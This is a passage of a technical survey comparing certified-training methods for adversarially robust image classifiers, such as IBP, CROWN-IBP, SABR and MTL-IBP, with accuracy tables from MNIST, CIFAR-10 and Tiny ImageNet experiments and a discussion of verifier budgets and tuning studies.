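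The two properties distinguish IBP from the rest but do not explain how the others rank. CROWN-IBP has both jumps and high sensitivity, yet on the fully connected MNIST network at 0.3 it certified 70.5%, compared with 57.0% for hBox, which has only the jumps, and 64.2% for DeepZ, which has only the high sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that counting the jumps and comparing the actual degrees would give a finer ranking.

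Attempts to repair the relaxations tended to remove one flaw but introduce another. For instance, if CROWN always uses x as its lower bound, it no longer switches between two bounds, but it has a new jump where u crosses zero, because the bound changes from x to the exact value of 0. None of the modified relaxations produced a better network than IBP.

### Widening the intervals on purpose

Relaxations differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of tightness. Jovanović and colleagues therefore made IBP looser without introducing jumps. Before every ReLU layer, they replaced each interval from l to u with one from l − ω to u + ω. A second version widens each end by a varying amount between 0 and ω. It is strictly tighter than the first for the same ω, but that amount jumps at regularly spaced values of the endpoint.

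The table gives certified accuracy for the convolutional MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, averaged over four runs:

| ω | No jumps | 1 jump per unit | 100 jumps per unit | 1,000 jumps per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 83.1% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 20.1% | 11.3% |
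| 5 | 13.4% | 21.1% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

In the first column, only the looseness of the bound changes, and certified accuracy falls steadily as the bound gets looser. The worse results that tighter relaxations often give are therefore not evidence that looseness itself is useful.

The other columns separate the effect of tightness from that of continuity, and they show that the benefit of a tighter bound outweighs the harm from a few jumps but not from many. With one jump per unit, the tighter bound does better than the continuous one at every ω. With 1,000 jumps, it does much worse from ω = 1 upwards, and the score falls to 11.3%, the same as a constant classifier's.

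Jovanović and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for this experiment in the main text or appendix. Clean accuracy must be at least as high as certified accuracy, so the networks in the first column classified at least 80.0% of clean digits correctly at ω = 1, but it is unclear how much clean accuracy they lost. In their main experiments, they certify each network with the same relaxation they used to train it. If they did so here, some of the fall in certified accuracy comes from a weaker proof rather than a worse network.

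### Unstable gradients or too much regularisation

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) attribute the worse results to a loss surface that is not smooth, so that the gradient changes too much from one step to the next. They trained CIFAR-10 networks while raising the radius to 8/255. At the beginning, tighter bounds gave a lower training loss, with 0.85 for CAP, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 1.64 for IBP. By the end, IBP had the lowest test error, at 73.2%, compared with 73.9% for CAP and 75.8% for CROWN-IBP.

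During training, the loss varied much more along the gradient direction with CAP and CROWN-IBP than with IBP. Successive gradients also pointed in less consistent directions, early in training for CAP and midway through for CROWN-IBP. This makes it harder for common optimisers to build up momentum.

Each relaxation produces a linear function of the pixels whose coefficients depend on the weights. To explain the worse results, Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the loss gradient can change in one step, which grows with the change in these coefficients. One term of the limit is also proportional to the radius, which fits the good results tight relaxations give at small radii. IBP bounds every ReLU by constants, so its coefficients are all zero and the terms that depend on them disappear.

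To test the idea, they designed a relaxation about as tight as CROWN-IBP but with a smoother loss. Training with it gave a test error of 70.9%, lower than the other three methods. This is better evidence than the ranking of existing relaxations, because they predicted the improvement before building the method. However, Jovanović and colleagues object that the proof assumes a smoothness that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP lack at their discontinuities. The proof therefore covers CAP but not most of the relaxations in question.

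Zhang and colleagues conjectured earlier that linear relaxations over-regularise the network. This need not contradict the other explanations, since shrinking the weights may be the easiest way to reduce a loss that is difficult to optimise. Separating the explanations requires keeping the bound fixed and changing the optimisation.

### Smoothing the loss

In 2020, Zhu and colleagues made an early attempt to improve training with linear relaxations by adding two penalties to the loss that push the network towards weights for which the relaxation is tight. The first penalises the difference between the relaxed bound and the network's real margin at the input that is worst under the relaxation. The second penalises unstable neurons whose real values at that input are far from the points where the relaxation touches the ReLU.

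The gains were consistent but mostly small. For a small MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, the penalties raised CAP's certified accuracy from 95.53% to 96.35% and its clean accuracy from 98.81% to 98.91%. For a larger CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 54.22% to 54.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 70.58% to 70.24%.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) keeps the relaxation and smooths the loss surface instead. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights and minimises the average loss over the noise. The averaged loss has no jumps. In the one-weight example, CROWN's lower bound declines gradually around w = 0 instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at a single point. Averaging also makes local minima shallower and can remove narrow ones. If σ is too small,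 the bad minima remain, and if it is too large, the surface becomes almost flat.

No one can compute this average exactly for a network, so they use two approximations:

- *PGPE* draws random changes to the weights, evaluates the loss after adding and after subtracting each one, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered it. It needs no gradients, so it registers jumps and even works with bounds that have no usable gradient.
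- *RGS* averages the ordinary gradients at a few randomly shifted weights. It is up to 40 times faster but can miss jumps. Around w = 0 in the example, it averages gradients of 0 and 1 and concludes that the bound is rising, although the smoothed bound is falling.

The first tests of PGPE used CNN3, a tiny network with 5,200 parameters for MNIST and 6,800 for CIFAR-10. The same complete verifier certified every network. Each table cell gives clean and certified accuracy.

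| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, ordinary | 96.02% / 91.23% | 91.02% / 77.23% | 48.05% / 37.69% | 34.63% / 25.72% |
| CROWN, ordinary | 95.95% / 90.04% | 85.70% / 66.69% | 47.70% / 36.72% | 33.06% / 22.97% |
| IBP, PGPE | 94.52% / 87.02% | 89.16% / 74.00% | 44.55% / 34.09% | 30.48% / 21.75% |
| CROWN, PGPE | 97.44% / 91.53% | 91.05% / 74.28% | 54.17% / 38.95% | 31.37% / 22.19% |

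With ordinary training, IBP beats CROWN on both measures in all four settings. A complete verifier certified the networks, so weak final proofs can't be the only cause of the paradox. With PGPE, the order reverses in every case. But at the two large radii, CROWN's lead in certified accuracy is less than half a percentage point, and IBP still has higher certified accuracy than CROWN-IBP.

CROWN with PGPE also beats ordinary IBP training, but only at the small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its clean accuracy is 6.1 points higher and its certified accuracy is 1.3 points higher. At the large radii, ordinary IBP has about 3 points more certified accuracy.

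Unlike the ordinary runs, the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks. PGPE also learns slowly, because 256 evaluations per step explore only 128 directions in a space of several thousand weights. The ranking could therefore partly reflect how much each relaxation disturbed a good starting point. The RGS results make this less likely, because RGS started from the same initial weights as ordinary training. On MNIST at 0.1, its certified accuracy rose with tightness, from 90.46% for IBP to 90.71% for CROWN-IBP and 91.88% for CROWN.

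RGS is fast enough for CNN5, a five-layer network with between 166,000 and 1.2 million parameters, depending on the dataset:

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.94% / 95.82% | 54.92% / 45.36% | 19.55% / 13.92% |
| CROWN | 98.50% / 95.95% | 65.43% / 53.16% | not reported |
| CROWN with RGS | 98.97% / 97.15% | 67.88% / 54.91% | 27.84% / 19.73% |

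On CIFAR-10, CROWN without smoothing beats IBP by 10.5 points of clean accuracy and 7.8 points of certified accuracy. Smoothing adds another 2.5 and 1.8 points. The paradox therefore does not appear for this network and radius, and most of the gain comes from replacing IBP with the tighter bound. Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more in deeper networks, where the looseness of interval bounds accumulates over more layers.

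These results also suggest that a tight relaxation does not necessarily over-regularise a network. On CNN3 at 2/255, RGS raised CROWN's clean accuracy from 47.70% to 54.93% without changing the bound.

At large radii, CROWN does worse than IBP even with smoothing. On CNN5 at 8/255, CROWN with RGS reached 40.10% clean and 25.25% certified accuracy, compared with 41.05% and 29.12% for IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that CROWN regularises too little here to make the network certifiable, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues conjectured. But the network was also easier to attack, with an adversarial accuracy of 25.93%, compared with 29.14% for IBP.

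Starting from the IBP-trained weights and continuing with CROWN and RGS gave 41.66% clean and 29.25% certified accuracy, slightly better than IBP on both measures. The same procedure on MNIST at radius 0.3 raised clean accuracy from 94.95% to 95.47% and certified accuracy from 87.71% to 88.69%. Good weights for the tighter bound therefore exist at large radii too, but training from the usual starting point does not find them, even with smoothing.

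Training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 takes one GPU-hour with IBP and about 350 with CROWN and RGS, at 2.2 GPU-hours for each of the 160 epochs. RGS only doubles the computation, so most of the increase comes from CROWN. PGPE would need an estimated 48 GPU-hours per epoch.

Balauca and colleagues did not have enough compute to train CNN7, the usual seven-layer network, with CROWN and RGS. They used a wider CNN5 instead, and the tighter bound more than made up for the smaller network. The CNN5, which has 1.25 million parameters on CIFAR-10 compared with CNN7's 17.2 million, reached 72.64% clean and 59.34% certified accuracy at 2/255. CNN7 trained with plain IBP reached 67.49% and 55.99%.

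Even so, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods, most of which reduce the looseness of its bounds by giving up the guarantee that the training loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

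## Training on part of the box: SABR and MTL-IBP

IBP gives a loss that is easy to optimise but usually much too high, and the excess grows with the size of the input box. SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), introduced by Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) in *Certified Training*, therefore passes only a small part of the box through the network, using an attack to choose a part where the loss is high. MTL-IBP, introduced by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, keeps the full box but trains on a weighted average of its IBP loss and the loss at an attacked input. Both training losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so these methods give up soundness during training, although the final proof still has to be sound.

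### SABR: a small box around an attacked input

SABR has one main setting, the box fraction λ, which lies between 0 and 1. Each training step does the following for every image:

1. Run PGD, normally for eight steps, to find an input in the perturbation set with a high loss.
2. Take a box of half-width λε around that input. If it extends beyond the perturbation set, move its centre just far enough for it to fit.
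3. Pass the small box through the network with interval bounds and compute the cross-entropy from the worst margins.

With λ = 1, this is ordinary IBP training. As λ approaches 0, it becomes adversarial training.

The effect appears in the network from the discussion of linear relaxations, which has hidden neurons ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b) and inputs a and b between −1 and 1. If the margin is 2.5 minus the sum of the two neurons, the true worst-case margin is 0.5, but IBP gives a lower bound of −1.5.

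Suppose PGD finds the point (1, 0), where the margin is 0.5. With λ = 0.1, SABR moves the centre to (0.9, 0), so a ranges from 0.8 to 1 and b from −0.1 to 0.1. Neither neuron can exceed 1.1, which gives a worst margin of 0.3. The loss is 0.55, compared with a true worst loss of 0.47 and an IBP loss of 1.70.

The method depends on how well the attack works. If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0), both neurons are off, the gradient is zero, and the search never moves. The small box around this point gives a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08, far below the true worst loss. Both neurons are off in a quarter of the perturbation set, so a quarter of random starts fail this way. PGD draws a new starting point each time the image is used in training, so it still finds the worst case in most training steps.

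Müller and colleagues compared the bounds with exact worst-case margins on two small MNIST networks, one trained with IBP and one with SABR. SABR's bounds were generally closer to the exact values than IBP's or PGD's, but they often missed the true worst case.

### How boxes grow through the layers

IBP's worst-case margin is the margin at the centre of the output box minus the box's half-width. The centre stays close to the network's output for the attacked input, because only unstable ReLUs shift it. Müller and colleagues therefore interpret the loss as a balance between accuracy on the attacked input and a penalty on the half-width. A smaller input box reduces the penalty, which allows higher accuracy.

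Shrinking the box reduces the penalty more than proportionally. Linear layers widen all boxes by the same factor, but the factor for ReLUs depends on the size of the box. When the box is tiny, active neurons keep their full width and the others have none, so the average factor is the share of neurons that are active. When the box is huge, nearly every neuron is unstable and the ReLU cuts off about half of its range, so the factor is about ½. Trained networks have more negative than positive ReLU inputs, so the factor starts below ½ and rises towards it as the box grows.

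Müller and colleagues prove that the average output width grows faster than in proportion to the input width whenever each negative centre is more likely than its positive counterpart. They also work out a simple case. Suppose the centres lie between −1 and 1, three quarters of them are negative, and each half is uniformly distributed. An input half-width δ of up to 1 then gives an average output half-width of

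δ/4 + δ²/8

This is 0.375 for δ = 1 and 0.026 for δ = 0.1, so making the input box a tenth as wide makes the output box about a fourteenth as wide. The effect compounds over several layers. The interval loss measured on trained networks grew roughly exponentially with λ after IBP or SABR training. On an adversarially trained network, it grew only slightly faster than linearly, probably because interval bounds left 65.5% of that network's ReLUs unstable, compared with 3.67% after SABR training.

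For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reduces the penalty further with ReLU shrinking, which multiplies the upper limit of every unstable ReLU's output by 0.8. An input range of −1 to 3 then gives an output range of 0 to 2.4 instead of 0 to 3. This range excludes values the neuron may take, so the bound is no longer sound even for the small box.

### MTL-IBP and its relatives

De Palma and colleagues show that much simpler losses give similar results. MTL-IBP treats resistance to attack and certifiability as two tasks, and MTL stands for multi-task learning. Its loss is

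(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and stays fixed during training. The older mixtures of Gowal and colleagues have the same form but use the clean loss instead of the adversarial one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this difference greatly affects certified accuracy. MTL-IBP reached 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy with PGD, but 81.22% and 36.09% with clean inputs, even though the clean version gave the IBP loss more weight. At 8/255, using clean inputs lowered certified accuracy only from 35.44% to 33.62% and raised clean accuracy from 53.35% to 55.62%.

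Two related losses combine the same ingredients in other ways. CC-IBP (CC for convex combination) averages the margins before computing the cross-entropy:

(1 − α) × margin at the attacked input + α × IBP margin

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which is the same as multiplying their powers:

(adversarial loss)^(1−α) × (IBP loss)^α

For the two-neuron example, with the attack at (1, 0), the losses are:

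| λ or α | SABR and CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

SABR and CC-IBP agree here only because the network is simple. De Palma and colleagues prove that the MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss at the same α. The difference is large for an image whose margin stays wide under attack but whose interval bounds are loose. With an adversarial margin of 10, an IBP margin of −5 and α = 0.1, CC-IBP has a combined margin of 8.5 and almost no loss. MTL-IBP has a loss of 0.50, so it still trains the network to make this image certifiable.

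A very small α can have a strong effect when the interval bounds are loose. If the adversarial loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is 100, α = 0.004 raises the MTL-IBP loss to 0.90 but the Exp-IBP loss only to 0.51. Exp-IBP therefore needs a larger α for the same effect.

### The case for an adjustable loss

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if the loss increases continuously and monotonically from the adversarial loss to the certified loss as a single parameter goes from 0 to 1. SABR, MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP all meet this definition.

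"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" argues that a training loss's ability to reach any point between the adversarial loss and the interval-bound loss matters more than the formula used to combine them. With too little weight on the interval bounds, even a complete verifier cannot finish its proofs, and with too much, clean accuracy falls. The best weight depends on the perturbation radius and the power of the verifier, so a method needs to be adjustable over the whole range.

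The best evidence in "Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" is a new set of SABR runs on Tiny ImageNet, with λ lowered from 0.4 to 0.01 and a stronger penalty on the size of the weights. Clean accuracy rose from the published 28.85% to 38.68%, and certified accuracy from 20.46% to 25.85%. The paper's three new losses reached 37.56% to 38.71% clean accuracy and 26.09% to 26.39% certified accuracy. The choice of formula therefore seems to matter little once the parameter is well chosen. The paper did not retune the older methods that lack such a parameter, so the runs do not show that expressivity is necessary.

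### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) introduces TAPS, which divides the network instead of the input box. TAPS uses intervals to pass the whole perturbation set through the first layers, then runs PGD inside the resulting box to search for the worst inputs to the remaining layers, with a separate attack for each wrong class. The box overestimates what the first layers can output, while PGD underestimates the worst loss within the box, so the two errors partly cancel. The point PGD finds has no ordinary gradient with respect to the box's limits, so TAPS defines a substitute. In each coordinate, a limit receives the full gradient when the point lies on it, and the fraction it receives falls to zero as the point approaches the middle of the box. TAPS multiplies the resulting loss by the IBP loss, which encourages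 certifiability. On a small network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst loss was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. A variant called STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's smaller input box.

### How λ and α affect accuracy

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1 and tested each on 1,000 images. Clean and adversarial accuracy rose as λ fell. Certified accuracy depended on the verifier:

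- With IBP, it fell quickly as λ dropped below 1.
- With CROWN, it fell more slowly but did not benefit from the more accurate networks.
- With branch and bound, it rose at first and then fell, once the networks became too hard to certify.

At λ = 1, the three verifiers certified nearly the same number of images. At smaller λ their counts differed more, and the differences were even larger for a narrower network.

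De Palma and colleagues found a similar pattern for α. Clean accuracy fell steadily as α rose, while certified accuracy under branch and bound could rise and then fall. At 8/255, the best balance was near α = 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255, it was near 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and in a narrow range around 0.1 for Exp-IBP. The table gives the values behind the main results in the two papers:

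| Dataset and radius | λ, SABR | α, MTL-IBP | α, CC-IBP | α, Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.1 | not reported |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.3 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, every method needs more weight on the interval bounds at the larger radius. Branch and bound is less effective there, so the network has to be easier to certify.

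The position of the small box matters as much as its size. Müller and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with λ = 0.05:

| Small box | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Around the PGD result, as in SABR | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Around the result of a one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Around the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| At a random position | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Around the PGD result, may extend outside the perturbation set | 80.0% | 61.9% |
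| As in SABR, but with CROWN-IBP bounds | 80.3% | 56.7% |

Without an attack, certified accuracy falls by more than half. In the last row, the generally tighter CROWN-IBP bounds give a worse network than plain intervals, which is the paradox of certified training on a small scale.

### Does the loss have to be close to the true worst loss?

Müller and colleagues attribute SABR's success to a closer estimate of the worst loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by holding back a fifth of the training images and training with several values of λ or α. The exact worst loss was out of reach, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin and used the resulting upper limit. For each method, they then compared the setting whose training loss was closest to this limit with the one that had the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss. The table shows clean and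 certified accuracy after retraining on all the training images:

| Method and radius | Closest estimate | Lowest sum of losses |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | 81.93% / 61.12% | 79.95% / 63.70% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 79.86% / 62.43% | 79.26% / 63.33% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 81.48% / 60.01% | 79.69% / 63.33% |
| CC-IBP, 8/255 | 51.45% / 35.29% | 53.62% / 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 57.15% / 33.84% | 57.15% / 33.84% |
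| SABR, 8/255 | 51.95% / 35.01% | 57.23% / 33.47% |

At 2/255, the networks with the lowest sum of losses were trained with losses above the branch-and-bound value, and therefore above the true worst loss. The closest estimates gave higher clean but lower certified accuracy. The table therefore shows that choosing λ or α by the accuracy of the estimate does not reliably give the best certified accuracy or the best balance between clean and certified accuracy. It does not show that a close estimate is harmful, because these results are mostly different points on the same trade-off.

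De Palma and colleagues give another argument against the original explanation. In their SABR runs at 2/255, they took the small box from a perturbation set with a radius of 4.2/255, so it could lie well outside the inputs that the network had to withstand. Training still produced a good network. Müller and colleagues also tested boxes that could extend outside the perturbation set, and certified accuracy rose slightly, which also supports this argument. The attack and the small box seem to help mainly by acting as an adjustable penalty, and less by covering the exact worst input.

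### The guarantee after unsound training

Unsound training cannot produce a false certificate, because the proof depends only on the finished weights. If training overlooked a real adversarial example, the proof for that image fails.

However, the network may need a much stronger verifier. De Palma and colleagues certified the same MTL-IBP networks in three ways:

| Dataset and radius | IBP | Better of CROWN and IBP | Branch and bound |
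|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |

At 2/255, interval bounds again certify none or almost none of the images, and branch and bound certifies almost 12 points more than the fast linear bounds. At 8/255, where α is much larger, the choice of verifier changes certified accuracy by less than a point.

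In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked them with fast incomplete verifiers:

| Training | Clean | Certified, incomplete verifier | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

With a complete verifier, the published certified accuracy for the same SABR settings is 62.84%. The two SABR figures come from different training runs, but their clean accuracies differ by less than half a point, so most of the 16.6-point gap must come from the verifier. With the incomplete verifier, IBP has the highest certified accuracy of the three methods, so the ranking depends on how much computation the proof may use.

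### Do large verification budgets inflate the gain?

This dependence makes comparisons between papers unreliable. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues object that papers often copy older methods' results even though the verifier and time budget differ. The original IBP and CROWN-IBP results came from interval bounds, whereas Müller and colleagues certified SABR with MN-BaB, a complete verifier that took about 28 hours on a CIFAR-10 network that had trained in about 7 hours. De Palma and colleagues allowed up to 30 minutes per image for verification.

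Müller and colleagues partly answered the objection by running MN-BaB on older networks too. At 2/255, the certified accuracy of a CROWN-IBP network rose from the published 53.97% to 58.19%, compared with 62.57% for SABR in the same test. The stronger verifier thus accounts for about half of the original gap. Even a perfect verifier couldn't close the rest, because attacks succeeded on enough images to limit the CROWN-IBP network's true robust accuracy to at most 59.58%.

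At 8/255, the objection holds for certified accuracy. With MN-BaB, the IBP network reached 35.30% and SABR reached 35.25%. SABR's remaining advantage was its clean accuracy, which was 52.00% compared with 48.94% for the IBP network. Measuring clean accuracy requires no verifier, so a larger verification budget cannot raise it.

MTL-IBP's gain on Tiny ImageNet does not depend on branch and bound. De Palma and colleagues certified 23.65% of the images for MTL-IBP using only CROWN and IBP. STAPS, the best earlier method in their comparison, had reached 22.16% with a complete verifier. A later section compares the methods with the same verifier and equally careful tuning.

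Very long time limits also seem unnecessary for ranking the methods. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and got the same Pareto fronts. The total time for all the SABR networks they verified at 2/255 fell from 1,585 to 227 hours, and the total for MTL-IBP fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

Even so, they want researchers to train networks that can be verified with little compute, rather than keep extending time limits to certify a few more images. They argue that the current practice restricts the field to groups with large computing resources. A slow proof is still valid, but it is of little use to someone who needs to certify new inputs as they arrive. For that purpose, the incomplete verifier's 46.29% is a better measure of SABR at 2/255 than the 62.84% in the original paper.

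## Clean and certified accuracy when all methods are tuned alike

Every recent ℓ∞ method has a parameter that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as SABR's box fraction or the weight on MTL-IBP's interval loss. Most papers report each method at one setting, and research groups have chosen their settings with different goals, verifiers and amounts of tuning. Two studies, from 2025 and 2026, retrained the main methods under common conditions. Their results help separate the accuracy lost to a training bound from the accuracy lost to poor tuning.

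### How to read a trade-off

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on at least one of them. If each network is better on one measure, neither dominates, and the choice depends on what the user needs. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that no other network trained with that method dominates.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Their Pareto front runs from 75.26% clean and 54.29% certified accuracy to 69.18% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy, a loss of 6.1 points of clean accuracy for a gain of 1.7 points of certified accuracy. Their CROWN-IBP front includes a network with 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, which is better on both measures than every IBP network they found.

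Comparing methods at only one setting each can make a method look better overall when it only makes a different trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, CTBENCH reports 35.97% clean and 27.73% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP, and 30.58% and 20.96% for SABR, so MTL-IBP leads by more than five points on both measures. In the 2026 study, MTL-IBP reached 39.80% and 30.45%, while SABR reached 42.10% and 27.42%. SABR now leads on clean accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy, so SABR's settings explain much of its deficit in CTBENCH.

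### Two studies with common conditions

For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues implemented six certified training methods and two forms of adversarial training in one code base. They used the same seven-layer network, CNN7, throughout and tuned each method by grid search, which tries values from a fixed list. They aimed for high certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. The final verifier, MN-BaB, could run for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

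CTBENCH also corrects faults in older code. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron using the mean and spread of its values over a batch of images. Some implementations changed these statistics several times within one training step, so the clean and certified parts of the loss came from slightly different networks. CTBENCH sets the statistics once per batch.

With these changes, certified accuracy rose for most methods, often by as much as the gains previously reported for new methods over old ones. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the best method's lead over IBP shrank from 0.52 points in the published results to 0.15. Most of IBP's improvement there came from tuning, which raised its certified accuracy from 93.18% to 93.80%. Running the published settings in the new code had raised it only from 93.10% to 93.18%.

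Kaulen and colleagues object that even a well-tuned single setting shows only one point of a trade-off. They therefore search for each method's whole front:

1. Train networks with ten random combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the training radius, the length of the warm-up and the weights on the losses. Measure clean accuracy, and estimate certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers.
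2. Fit a statistical model that predicts both accuracies for untried settings and estimates its own uncertainty.
3. Train a network with the settings that should enlarge the area under the front most, then update the model.
4. Stop after 100 networks. Combine the fronts from three such searches, which makes 300 trials per method on each benchmark.
5. Run the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on the networks on the combined front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If there are more than five, skip near-duplicates.

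On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the three searches together took 96 hours for IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP, using one graphics processor for each search.

The table gives one network from each front, with clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues chose these networks to compare well with earlier published results, so they lie at different points on their fronts. The clean accuracies for ordinary training come from CTBENCH, which uses the same architecture.

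| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% / not reported | 91.27% / not reported | 47.96% / not reported |
| IBP | 71.40% / 55.54% | 52.59% / 35.09% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.78% / 59.86% | 55.11% / 33.77% | 32.38% / 20.71% |
| SABR | 81.96% / 64.11% | 56.06% / 34.26% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 55.29% / 34.49% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

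At 2/255, clean accuracy is 9.3 points below ordinary training with SABR and 19.9 points below with IBP. The gaps are 5.9 and 13.7 points on Tiny ImageNet, and 35.2 and 38.7 points at 8/255. The choice of method therefore affects clean accuracy much more at the small radii than at the large one.

### Small radii

At radius 2/255, the CROWN-IBP network in the table beats the IBP network by 5.4 points in clean accuracy and 4.3 points in certified accuracy, which is good evidence that a tighter training bound can improve both. The searches for the two methods covered the same settings except for β, the weight on the tighter CROWN-IBP bound. Kaulen and colleagues let β fall from 1 to any value during training. In the three CROWN-IBP settings they list for this radius, β ends between 0.87 and 1, so these networks trained mostly on the tighter bound throughout.

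CTBENCH shows a much smaller advantage for CROWN-IBP, of 0.1 points in clean accuracy and 1.1 points in certified accuracy. Its chosen settings include no clean loss for either method, and it uses loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding every margin. Kaulen and colleagues left loss fusion out on CIFAR-10 because CROWN-IBP generally did better without it.

The true CROWN-IBP front may be even better than the one found, because the area under the front was still growing late in the search. It increased by 2.9% during the last 25 trials of each search, compared with 0.6% for IBP and no increase for MTL-IBP.

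SABR and MTL-IBP do better than CROWN-IBP, even though they use plain interval bounds. One SABR network has 79.90% clean and 64.49% certified accuracy, which dominates every network on the CROWN-IBP front. Reducing the influence of a loose bound therefore improved the trade-off more than CROWN-IBP's tighter bound did. SABR and MTL-IBP differ little from each other. SABR tends to have higher clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 64.61%, 0.12 points above SABR's.

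The tighter bound has no clear advantage on Tiny ImageNet, although the radius is smaller. The IBP network in the table beats the CROWN-IBP network by 1.9 points in clean accuracy and 0.1 points in certified accuracy. At the other end of the fronts, CROWN-IBP reaches 30.82% clean and 22.20% certified accuracy, and IBP reaches 31.92% and 21.82%. In CTBENCH, CROWN-IBP was ahead by 1.7 and 2.3 points. The number of classes, the use of loss fusion and the limited search could each have contributed to the different result, so the advantage on CIFAR-10 may not hold for small radii in general.

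### The large radius

At 8/255, the four methods have similar fronts. The table gives the network with the highest clean accuracy and the one with the highest certified accuracy from each:

| Training | Highest clean accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
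| MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 51.87% / 35.74% |

The four methods' highest certified accuracies are within one percentage point of each other. The combined front includes at least one network from every method. IBP and CROWN-IBP are stronger at high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP are stronger at high certified accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, another large radius, tuned IBP has the highest certified accuracy of the four, at 94.00%.

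CROWN-IBP's early lead over IBP at 8/255 has disappeared. With Zhang and colleagues' 33 schedules in 2019, CROWN-IBP had about ten points more clean accuracy than IBP at a certified accuracy of 30%. Tuned IBP now reaches 56.87% clean and 32.83% certified accuracy, compared with CROWN-IBP's 55% and 30% at the time.

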